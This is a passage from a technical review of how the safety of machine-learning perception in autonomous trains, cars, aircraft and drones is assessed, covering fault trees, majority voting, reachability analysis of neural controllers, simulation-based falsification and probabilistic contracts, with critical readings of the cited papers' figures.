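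Weather is the only common cause that the assessment treats separately. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one of the two channels to detect fog, snow or a sandstorm and trigger an emergency stop, for example because successive images show no recognisable shapes. This is plausible for dense fog, but low sun or thin mist may hide the obstacle and still leave plenty of recognisable shapes in the image.

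### Searching for an unknown kind of obstacle

The 4% miss rate is an assumption, and a real assessment would have to measure it. Gleirscher and colleagues want to avoid simply counting misses, because confirming a very low rate that way takes too many images. They first divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can turn gradually into the other without the network's output ever changing.

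They then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem. With 100 equally common classes, it takes about 519 draws on average, and more if some classes are rare.

The test is mainly meant to find out whether the network always misses some other kind of obstacle. The analyst adds a hypothetical class with probability pᵤ, calculates how many draws it would take to find it, and continues the test for that many draws. If no new class appears, the analyst concludes with a given confidence that no such class exists.

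The classes help engineers see which kinds of image the test has covered, but they do not reduce the number of images needed to rule out a rare blind spot. If one obstacle in a million belongs to the hidden class, engineers need about three million independent draws for a 95% chance of finding one, however they group the other obstacles. The database also has to contain such obstacles in realistic numbers.

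Peleska and colleagues developed the approach further in a project led by Airbus, and hope to apply it to aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically. Their report describes how to compute the classes from a trained network. It also adds pᵤ to the measured miss rate as a cautious allowance for blind spots that the test may not have found. They kept the check based on pixel patterns, so the report leaves the question of shared misses open.

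### When a vote does worse than its members

In the freight train, one detection is enough to report an obstacle. Many redundant systems take a majority vote instead, which treats misses and false alarms alike. If three channels each miss 4% of obstacles independently, the probability that all three miss the same obstacle is 0.0064%, but the probability that at least two miss it is 0.47%. A majority vote would therefore miss 73 times as many obstacles as a rule that accepts any detection, but it would raise fewer false alarms.

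In *Architecture-based Software Reliability incorporating Fault Tolerant Machine Learning*, Nafreen, Bhattacharya and Fiondella test a majority vote on real data. Their architecture-based reliability model is a Markov chain whose states are software components. Each component has a reliability, the probability that it works correctly before passing control to the next. For a learned component, they use the classifier's accuracy as its reliability.

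Their system repeats a cycle of perception, decision and execution. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the reliabilities of these components, and q the probability that another cycle follows. The probability that the system finishes without a failure is

R = (1 − q) · r₁r₂r₃ / (1 − q · r₁r₂r₃)

The formula printed in the paper leaves out the factor 1 − q, so it can give values above 1. With the factor included, a system that fails in one cycle in 1,000 and runs for ten cycles on average has a reliability of about 99%.

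The perception component uses sensor data from simulated aircraft engines to predict whether an engine has fewer than 70 operating cycles left and needs maintenance. Nafreen and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier and compared each of them with a majority vote of all three:

| Perception component | Reliability of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 73.95% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 69.90% |
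| Majority vote | 68.48% |
| Neural network | 66.39% |

The paper's text ranks the vote second, but by these figures it comes third. The neural network performed erratically, and its errors were correlated with those of the other two classifiers. Assuming that the system runs only one cycle gives a rough idea of the effect. The table then implies accuracies of 84%, 79% and 75% for the three classifiers and 78% for the vote. If the classifiers' errors were independent, the vote would be right 89% of the time.

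The paper also tests a formula that predicts the vote's accuracy from each classifier's accuracy and the correlation between each pair. The formula gave no valid result for 18 of 200 data points. Its predictions were wrong by up to 11 percentage points, though they improved with more training data. Errors of this size are tolerable when comparing early designs but far too large for a safety objective.

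Another limitation is that the model counts any wrong classification as a failure of the whole system, so an unnecessary maintenance visit weighs as much as an engine failure in flight. The Markov chains built from confusion matrices avoid this problem because they model the consequences of each kind of error separately.

### Tracing errors back to their causes

An overall error rate does not show which errors will occur together. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, therefore breaks a failure down into a chain of events, adapted from a standard model in which faults lead to errors and errors lead to failures:

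1. A cause, such as a lack of certain training data, gives the network a weakness.
2. A particular input, called a triggering condition, exposes the weakness, and the network gives a wrong answer.
3. If later processing does not correct the answer, the system fails.

In the braking example, the network might learn to rely on crisp edges because the training data contains few worn signs. It would then miss a worn sign in all 12 images, and the vote over the images could not correct the error. Random camera noise would cause isolated misses, which the vote usually removes. Burton similarly notes that later processing can filter out frequent but scattered errors, while consecutive errors are harder to detect. A requirement should therefore limit the number of consecutive errors as well as the average error rate.

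The paper applies the model to a network that detects pedestrians. These are some of the entries:

| Error | Weakness | Cause | Countermeasure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the image | Robustness certificates |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False alarm | Poor generalisation | Distribution shift | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

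Some kinds of misses may have no effective countermeasure during operation, so training has to prevent them. False alarms are often easier to filter out. Burton therefore considers it reasonable to accept more scattered false alarms in return for fewer misses.

The model contains no error rates of its own, but it can improve a fault tree. Instead of a single event "the channel misses the obstacle", the engineer can enter a separate event for each known cause. A cause that affects several channels appears as the same event in each of their branches. Suppose A and B are independent misses in the two channels of the train module, and C is low sun that blinds both. The minimal cut sets are then {A, B} and {C}, and the probability of missing an obstacle is approximately

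P(A) · P(B) + P(C)

The single-element set {C} shows the engineer at once that the second camera offers no protection against low sun.

If low sun blinds all six cameras for one obstacle in 1,000, the hazard rate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the limit. Adding a radar that is unaffected by the sun and has a miss rate of 4% would reduce the hazard rate to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, still 33 times the limit. Without the radar, a monitor that stops the train in such light would have to detect 99.88% of these cases in time to meet the limit.

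## Analysing the neural network itself inside the control loop

Reachability analysis keeps the network in the model, weights included, instead of replacing it with a contract, a confusion matrix or a basic event in a fault tree. It computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can enter. If this set contains no unsafe state, the modelled system is safe from every starting state the analysis covers. This result doesn't depend on an assumed error rate or on errors being independent. The method works for small networks that receive a few physical quantities, such as a distance and a speed. For a network that receives camera images, the analysis also needs a model of what the camera sees, and most of the difficulty comes from that model.

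### One cycle of the analysis

The analysis starts from a set of states, because nobody knows a vehicle's exact starting position. Each control cycle then has three steps:

1. Pass the set through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a set that contains every command the network could give.
2. Apply the equations of motion to the states and commands, to obtain a set that contains every possible next state.
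3. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states, then use it as the start of the next cycle.

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so tools enclose them in simpler, larger ones. A proof based on a larger set is still valid, but if that set includes an unsafe state that the system never enters, the tool can only return "unknown".

Suppose a vehicle starts between 1 and 2 metres to the right of the centre line. In each cycle, a network with two hidden neurons turns the position x into a sideways correction u, and the next position is x + u:

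h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

For x between 1 and 2, h₁ is between 1 and 2 and h₂ is 0, so u is between −1 and −0.5. Adding the lower bounds of x and u gives 0, and adding their upper bounds gives 1.5, so the next position is between 0 and 1.5 metres.

The network actually halves the distance every time, so the true range is 0.5 to 1 metre. Interval arithmetic has combined the position x = 1 with the correction −1, which the network gives only at x = 2. The excess grows from cycle to cycle:

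| Cycle | True positions (m) | Computed interval (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.875 |
| 7 | 0.008 to 0.016 | −8.5 to 8.6 |

By the seventh cycle, the vehicle is within 2 centimetres of the line, but the computed interval extends beyond an 8-metre taxiway edge on both sides.

Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, does this with star sets. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all points of the form

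x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is a fixed point, the v's are directions, and the linear inequalities Pα ≤ q limit the variables α. The starting interval in the example is x = 1.5 + 0.5α, with α between −1 and 1. The network maps it to u = −0.75 − 0.25α, so the sum x + u is 0.75 + 0.25α, which ranges from exactly 0.5 to 1. Because the position and the command share the same α, the calculation excludes the impossible combination.

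An exact analysis still has to split the star in two at every neuron whose input can be either positive or negative. NNV can instead keep a single, larger star to limit the number of cases. Verisig, another tool for closed loops, uses Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition with a category for closed loops that contain neural networks, whereas VNN-COMP tests networks on their own. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the results of four tools, CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax, on 12 benchmarks. NNV and Verisig took part in earlier years. These are some of the results:

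| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Simple car that must reach a target | 4 | 500 | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor that must reach and hold an altitude | 12 | 192 | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | No tool decided it |

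The benchmark networks have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, which makes them far smaller than the image classifiers in VNN-COMP. The number of control cycles can matter more than the size of the network. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart by acting every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the enclosure can grow over 500 cycles. Only CORA succeeded, after reducing the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width. The proof covers 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original starting set. The docking benchmark has simple dynamics, but its safety requirement compares the spacecraft's speed with its distance from the other spacecraft, and both are nonlinear functions of the state variables. JuliaReach could prove it only after halving the range of starting velocities.

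Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the over-approximation but multiplies the computation. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor. Training a controller to be robust against small input changes can also make it easier to verify. One benchmark has two controllers of the same size for a robot that must avoid an obstacle, only one of which was trained this way. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412 seconds.

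Some verdicts depend on how the rest of the system is modelled. In a collision avoidance benchmark, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved safety if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. In a pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved safety, because it models a controller that acts continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds.

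The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. JuliaReach cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

The 2026 version of NNV can also analyse networks for video and graph-structured data, and allow for small errors in the weights, such as those caused by storing them with fewer digits on an on-board computer. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, letting every weight in one layer vary by 0.2% of the layer's range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits. NNV proved that the answer stays correct for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved this for 13. NNV does not yet model rounding in the on-board calculations.

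### From a few inputs to camera images

Many of these tools become more precise by dividing the input space into cells. If an analyst divides each input into ten intervals, a taxiing controller that receives only the position and heading has 100 cells. The version of TaxiNet in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. Even this tiny image has 128 inputs and therefore 10¹²⁸ cells.

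Nearly all of those cells contain images that look nothing like a runway, and no established method describes mathematically which images a real camera might produce, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out. Both of the following approaches avoid this problem by adding a model of the camera in front of the network. The combined network has only a few inputs, so existing tools can analyse it.

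### A camera written as a neural network

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) derives the camera model from geometry. The aircraft approaches a runway with a camera of 16 by 16 pixels, each either 0 or 1. The only visible objects are the runway's two long edges. A pixel is 1 if the image of a runway edge crosses one of the pixel's four sides.

They rewrite this rule as a ReLU network with weights calculated by hand. Perspective involves division, which a ReLU network cannot reproduce exactly, so they describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway edge appear in the image. The remaining steps are then piecewise linear. This network uses 68 neurons per pixel, or 17,408 for each runway edge, and feeds into a trained controller with two layers of 128 neurons.

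Santa Cruz and Shoukry then work backwards from the safety requirement. They divide the states into 4,096 boxes and calculate how far the command anywhere in a box may differ from the command at its centre without making an unsafe state reachable. A network verifier checks that the controller stays within this limit in each box. It found the controller safe and took an average of 76 seconds per box. At this rate, all 4,096 boxes would take about three and a half days.

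The proof covers every image the modelled camera can produce, including those that tests would miss. But the model contains no noise, clouds, shadows or other markings, and the search for unsafe states covers only the next 20 steps, or two seconds. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the missing noise and the extra computation needed for more pixels among the main limitations. A geometric model suits a runway because the runway's shape is known and simple, but nobody could write a similar model for every obstacle on a taxiway.

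### A learned image generator

Katz and colleagues instead learn the camera model from data. As in the taxiing benchmark described earlier, a generator network produces an image from the position, the heading and two extra numbers. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The extra numbers are meant to capture differences between images taken from the same position and heading, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

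The generator was trained on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from one 200-metre stretch of a runway. With the generator connected to TaxiNet, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image can cause in each cell of positions and headings. The aircraft's dynamics then determine which cells it could enter next. Katz and colleagues proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds.

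The proof does not formally cover real images, because the generator will almost never reproduce one exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore use a verifier to measure how far each training image is from the most similar image that the generator can produce for the same state. A small distance is encouraging, but the network may still react differently to the two images. One could extend the proof to all images within that distance of a generated one, but this would bring back the 128 separate pixel inputs.

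The measurement is still important because a poor generator can make a proof easier. A network is more likely to pass when it has to handle fewer kinds of image, and one of the simplified generators showed signs of mode collapse, meaning it produced too little variety. Even a generator that matched the training images perfectly would leave out anything missing from them, such as snow or another runway.

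### Bounding the perception error region by region

A third approach works with the error in the estimated state instead of the images. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) measure this error in recorded runs, derive a statistical bound from it and use the bound in a reachability analysis.

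Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. Sort N past errors by size and take the one in position

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The next error is then at most this large with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 past errors and α = 5%, k is 95. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the past errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

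This reasoning requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it does require the errors to be exchangeable, which means that changing their order would not change their joint probability. Errors in successive images of one run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. Geng and colleagues therefore treat each run as a single unit:

1. They record many runs of the complete system, with the true and the estimated state at every step.
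2. They divide the state space into regions and note the largest error that each run produces in each region. A search algorithm places the borders so that the bounds are tight, especially in regions that the system visits often or early.
3. They divide the permitted 5% among the regions and compute a conformal bound for each one.
4. They pass the bounds to Verisig, which allows the estimate to be wrong by up to the bound of the region that the system is in.

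The chances of exceeding the individual bounds add up to at most 5%, so a new run has at least a 95% probability of staying inside the computed sets from start to finish. This guarantee is stronger than the perception contract for the landing aircraft, which a share of individual estimates could violate. Zheng and colleagues see such bounds as a way to include measured uncertainty in a perception component's contract.

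### Results for Mountain Car and a racing car

In the first case study, Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. One network estimates the car's position from images of 400 by 600 pixels, and a second network with two layers of 16 neurons controls the thrust. In the second case study, an F1Tenth racing car with a laser scanner takes a corner in a corridor. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs for each system and kept half for testing.

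They compared their bounds with an earlier method that sets a separate bound for each time step:

| System and bounds | Total size of the reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain Car, by time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car, by time step | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |

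For Mountain Car, using regions reduces the total size by a fifth, but Verisig takes five times as long because it has to follow several cases whenever a set crosses a border. With only two regions, the sets are far larger than with bounds by time step. For the racing car, the sizes are almost equal, but the proven distance from the wall increases from 20 to 21 centimetres, and a higher share of test runs stays within the bounds.

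The racing car's controller accounts for most of the analysis's computing time. Whenever the set contains some states that call for a left turn and others that call for a right turn, the analysis has to follow both branches. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by merging similar ones into a larger set. With at most 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and proved a distance of only 9 centimetres. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and proved 21 centimetres, and allowing more branches did not increase this distance.

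The guarantee applies only if new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The Mountain Car images were blurred, unlike the network's training images, and Geng and colleagues describe this as a test under distribution shift. However, the runs used to compute the bounds had the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle a network that performs poorly in known conditions, but not that it can handle conditions that change after the bounds are set.

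A 5% chance of leaving the computed sets is also very high for one corner that takes five seconds. Lowering it requires more data, because position k exists in the list only if N is at least 1/α − 1. For α = 10⁻⁷, a single region needs about ten million recorded runs, or about 70 million if seven regions share the risk equally. The bound would then be the largest error observed, which might be too large for any proof.

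### Steering directly from the image

Some networks turn the camera image directly into a steering angle. This end-to-end design has no position estimate, so there is no perception error to bound. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) analyse four such networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, on a highway and an arterial road in the driving simulator CARLA. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and another on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

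At regular points along the road, they render the same view in clear weather and in a difficult condition, such as fog, and blend the two:

image(s) = clear + s · (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The images all depend on a single number, s, so a verifier can cover every value of s at once. Ghalan and colleagues divide the range of s into 16 parts and bound the possible steering angles for each part with CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the network. The analysis takes a few minutes on one graphics processor and gives, for every recorded view, a proven limit on how far any blend can move the steering angle from its clear-weather value.

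To judge whether a deviation is dangerous, they calculate how far a constant steering error δ moves the car sideways in T seconds:

sideways distance = v²T²δ / (2L)

Here v is the car's speed, 8.9 m/s, and L is the distance between its axles, 3 metres. The car has 0.67 metres of room on either side. T is 1.85 seconds, based on the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway. The largest tolerable error is then about 0.84 degrees. A network passes if its average deviation over the whole route stays below this limit, even if s takes a different value at every point.

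On the highway, the verdicts matched the test drives in every case. The arterial road produced more surprising results, given here as multiples of the tolerable error:

| Network and condition | Test drives in the full condition | Deviation in the full condition | Worst deviation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | Left the lane | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 all along the route |
| Clear-trained, low sun | Left the lane | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 all along the route |
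| Mixed-trained, fog | Stayed in the lane | Below 1 | 1.18, with s changing along the route |
| Mixed-trained, night | Stayed in the lane | Below 1 | 1.21, with s changing along the route |

Both networks in the first two rows would pass a check of the full condition alone but fail the check of all blends. The cars left the lane in the full condition even though the calculated deviation there was within the limit, which reveals a weakness in the pass criterion. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the worst case lay between the tested conditions and that this explains the failures, but a worse result at s = 0.41 cannot explain failures that occurred in the full condition.

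One likely reason is that the criterion averages over 133 points along the whole route, while the limit is based on an error that lasts 1.85 seconds. If the deviation is ten times the limit at two neighbouring points and zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.15 times the limit, although the car would leave its lane at once. Errors to the left and right also cancel out. Ghalan and colleagues first tried the single worst image, but this rejected networks that drive well. An average over a moving window of about two seconds would fit the derivation of the limit better.

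The analysis also leaves out feedback. Once a car drifts, its camera takes images from positions that the recorded views do not include, so the calculated steering ranges no longer apply. A reachability analysis would follow the car to those positions, but it would also need images from them.

The blends may also differ from real intermediate conditions, since thin fog does not necessarily look like an even mix of a clear image and a foggy one. Ghalan and colleagues had earlier abandoned a mathematical fog model because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog, although the images looked similar. They have not yet tested driving in the intermediate conditions, which would show whether the predicted failures occur.

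## Simulation: finding system failures and bounding their probability

Reachability analysis needs the network's weights and equations for the vehicle's motion. Engineers who buy a camera system from a supplier may have neither, but they can still run it in a simulator. Falsification searches for a simulated run that violates a requirement, which gives engineers a failure to fix. Statistical testing draws runs at random from a defined set of scenarios to bound how often the system fails.

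### A classifier that is always right, and one that is always wrong

A search for failures needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides a measure called robustness. For the requirement "the distance to the obstacle is always greater than zero", the robustness of a run is the smallest distance during that run. A negative value means that the run violates the requirement, so the search program varies inputs such as the initial speed to look for a run with negative robustness.

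A camera makes the search much harder, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, therefore divide the work between two programs. One analyses the vehicle and its controller, and the other analyses the classifier. They work together as follows:

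1. The vehicle analyser simulates the system with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and records which combinations of initial speed and distance are safe.
2. It repeats this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. It selects the combinations that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. They form the region of uncertainty, where safety depends on the classifier's answers.
4. The classifier analyser generates images of situations in this region and looks for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
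5. The vehicle analyser simulates the complete system with these images. If a run violates the requirement, the search has succeeded. Otherwise the programs update the region and continue until they find a violation or run out of time.

This excludes situations that are unsafe even with perfect perception, since the fault lies elsewhere in the system. It also excludes situations that are safe even if every classification is wrong, since there is no reason to search them for misclassifications.

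In step 4, the classifier analyser changes features of a scene instead of single pixels. In the main example, it places a car on a picture of a desert road and varies the car's sideways position, distance and the brightness. Each feature is scaled from 0 to 1, so every point in a cube corresponds to an image. The analyser picks points from sequences that cover the cube more evenly than random points would. In one dimension, for example, the Halton sequence can begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8.

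The program then interpolates between the tested points to map where the classifier probably fails. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the map disagreed with the network on 8.7% of 300 new images, so it is only a guide to which images are worth testing.

### A car that brakes for a stationary vehicle

The main example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. Its radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relies on a camera and AlexNet to detect the stationary vehicle ahead. The search covers initial speeds up to 40 mph and initial distances up to 60 metres.

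AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. Dreossi and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few such pictures. They simulated several combinations of speed and distance from the region of uncertainty:

| Initial speed | Initial distance | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
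| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | Harmless misclassification |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | Harmless misclassification |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | Harmless misclassification |

The simulated car can drive through the obstacle, so −24.60 means the car got 24.6 metres past the obstacle. In the second case, moving the obstacle to the side of the road, where AlexNet recognises it, raised the robustness to 9.09, which confirms that the misclassification caused the collision.

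A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away. This error has no effect on the braking system, which uses radar at that distance, although an engineer looking only at the network might consider it the worst error.

In another case study, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for cows. Its network was 95% accurate on validation images. The analyser varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of misclassified images. Most of those tried in the simulator led to a collision.

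### Why an unsuccessful search proves nothing

The search tests only a finite number of points. If the dangerous images fill 0.01% of the cube, 1,000 random points have a 90% chance of missing all of them. The cube also covers only a tiny part of what a camera can see, since its images all show one road, one car and no rain. Dreossi and colleagues accept that they cannot expect such a search to prove the system correct.

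The two imaginary classifiers also leave out mixtures of right and wrong answers. In the railway simulations described earlier, the typical dangerous sequence was a correctly detected go signal followed by a missed stop signal. A detector that missed every signal would be safe, because the controller stops the train when its map shows a signal but none is detected. Both extremes would then be safe, so the region of uncertainty would not include the dangerous situation.

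Dreossi and colleagues suggest that their framework could support proofs if a verifier analysed both extremes and a systematic method covered the region between them. Such a proof would also have to show that no mixture of right and wrong answers is worse than always being wrong.

A targeted search does not estimate a failure rate either. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, points out that scenarios chosen to expose failures do not directly show how often those failures occur in operation. For example, if a car collides in three of six selected scenarios, that does not mean it crashes half the time.

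### Scenic and VerifAI

Later tools from the same research community made it easier to describe and search scenarios. *Scenic* (2020) presents a programming language for describing scenes, such as one with a car at a random position in a lane. Each program defines a probability distribution from which a simulator can draw any number of scenes. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that runs these scenes, checks the requirement and records the failures in a table. Engineers can then look for features that the failures share, or use the failures to generate new training data. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) explains that some of VERIFAI's search methods use earlier results to choose the next test.

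In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used both tools to test a self-driving car that turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road. The pedestrian starts after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and walks on. The Scenic program draws each value uniformly from its range. The centres of the car and the pedestrian must stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

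Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% violated the requirement. The violations formed no simple pattern, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them. Because VerifAI drew the runs at random from the Scenic program, 2% is a fair estimate of the violation rate under that program. The estimate doesn't apply to real pedestrians because the program assumes hesitation times are uniformly distributed between 1 and 3 seconds, and theirs are not.

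### ScenicProver: components that a simulator can run

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine this kind of sampling with contracts. An ordinary Scenic program can contain any Python code, and that code can read or change anything in the simulated world. This is convenient for testing, but it makes it impossible to analyse one part separately. ScenicProver therefore requires every component to declare four kinds of connection:

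| Component | Inputs from other components | Outputs to other components | Sensor values from the environment | Actions on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | None | Distance | View of the road ahead | None |
| Throttle controller | Distance, speed | Throttle | None | None |
| Vehicle actuator | Throttle | None | None | Accelerate or brake |

The code inside a component can be anything from a simple formula to a neural network.

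Each contract covers a complete run, with a guarantee such as "the reported distance is always within 0.1 metres of the true one". A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. ScenicProver gives each contract a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies it, and a confidence c in that bound. The bound can come from three sources:

- **Tests:** the program simulates a fixed number of random runs, counts the successes and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound.
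- **Proofs:** the engineer supplies a proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies it. The contract then holds with probability 1. This works for components with simple code, without loops.
- **Assumptions:** the engineer enters p and c directly, for example from a sensor manufacturer's specification.

If every test run succeeds, the bound from testing follows from the same calculation as the 3/n rule. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure give a lower bound of about 99.3% on the probability of success.

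### Combining two contracts

Suppose perception satisfies its contract in at least 95% of runs and the brakes satisfy theirs in at least 99%, each with 99.9% confidence. Perception then fails in at most 5% of runs and the brakes in at most 1%. Even if the two never fail in the same run, at most 6% of runs contain a failure. The general rule is

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ · c₂

Here it gives p = 0.95 + 0.99 − 1 = 94%, with a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%.

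Unlike multiplying probabilities in a fault tree, the rule for p does not require the two components to fail independently. Assuming independence would raise the guarantee only slightly here, to 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05%. But the failure probabilities add up, so with ten components at 99% each, the rule guarantees only 90% for the system.

The rule for c assumes independence only between the pieces of evidence, which would not hold for two contracts tested on the same runs. Adding the two risks of a wrong bound would avoid this assumption and also give 99.8%, so the assumption makes little difference here.

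A different rule applies when two contracts cover different conditions for the same component. If a share q of the scenarios meets the first contract's assumption, the combined bound is

p = q · p₁ + (1 − q) · p₂

An engineer who can prove the contract for good weather needs to simulate only bad weather. ScenicProver draws scenarios as usual but counts those in the proven conditions as successes without running them. This saves time only if it can tell from the start of a scenario whether those conditions hold. Vin and colleagues call combining two contracts this way a weak merge, because the result guarantees only what at least one of them guarantees.

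### Emergency braking with three sensors

The first case study is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the one ahead. It has three distance sensors:

- The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide.
- The laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow.
- The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee.

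The car uses the median of the three values. If two of them are within 0.1 metres of the truth, the median is too, because it always lies in the range between them. When the car ahead is wide and the weather is clear, perception is therefore accurate whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, and also proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the reported distance is too small. They assumed that full braking works as specified in at least 99% of runs.

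They then spent eight hours on simulations without using the sensor guarantees, and another eight hours using them. The counts below leave out samples that the tool rejected:

| | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Successes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Runs with an inaccurate distance | 220 | 197 |
| Observed success rate of perception | 93.88% | 96.43% |
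| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the combination rule, which gives 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes of simulation with the sensor guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them.

They describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the system as a whole, but their published evidence shows that both sets of simulations tested only perception, and that both bounds rely on the same proof for the controller and the same assumption about the brakes. The comparison therefore measures the value of the sensor guarantees. A test of the whole car might have given a higher bound than either, since a distance error of more than 0.1 metres counts as a failure here even if the car never gets too close.

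The counts are also inconsistent. Counting extra successes narrows the confidence interval, but this explains only about 0.5 of the 3 percentage points gained. The rest comes from the higher observed success rate. Both rates estimate the same probability in the same scenarios, and the difference between them is much too large to be chance. If perception never fails in good conditions, failures should be rarer across all conditions than in the difficult ones alone, but the simulated failure rate was 6.1% across all conditions and 5.4% in the difficult ones. Either the simulated sensors break their guarantees in good conditions, in which case the argument for the 94.59% bound fails even for the simulated car, or the two sets of simulations differed in some other way.

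### A drone near a wall

In the second case study, an inspection drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and from the floor. It estimates its position in two ways, by satellite navigation and by combining camera images with motion sensor readings. For each direction it uses the smaller of the two estimated distances, so an error in one estimate is dangerous only if the other is wrong too.

Vin and colleagues assume that both estimates are within 0.3 metres of the truth when satellite reception is good and the wind is within its rated limits. They prove that the drone is then safe, given a further assumption about how it responds to commands. Simulations cover the remaining conditions. Each of the two methods again had eight hours:

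| | Whole-system testing | Proof and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Successes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,980 |
| Violations | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound, 99.9% confidence | 99.61% | 99.81% |

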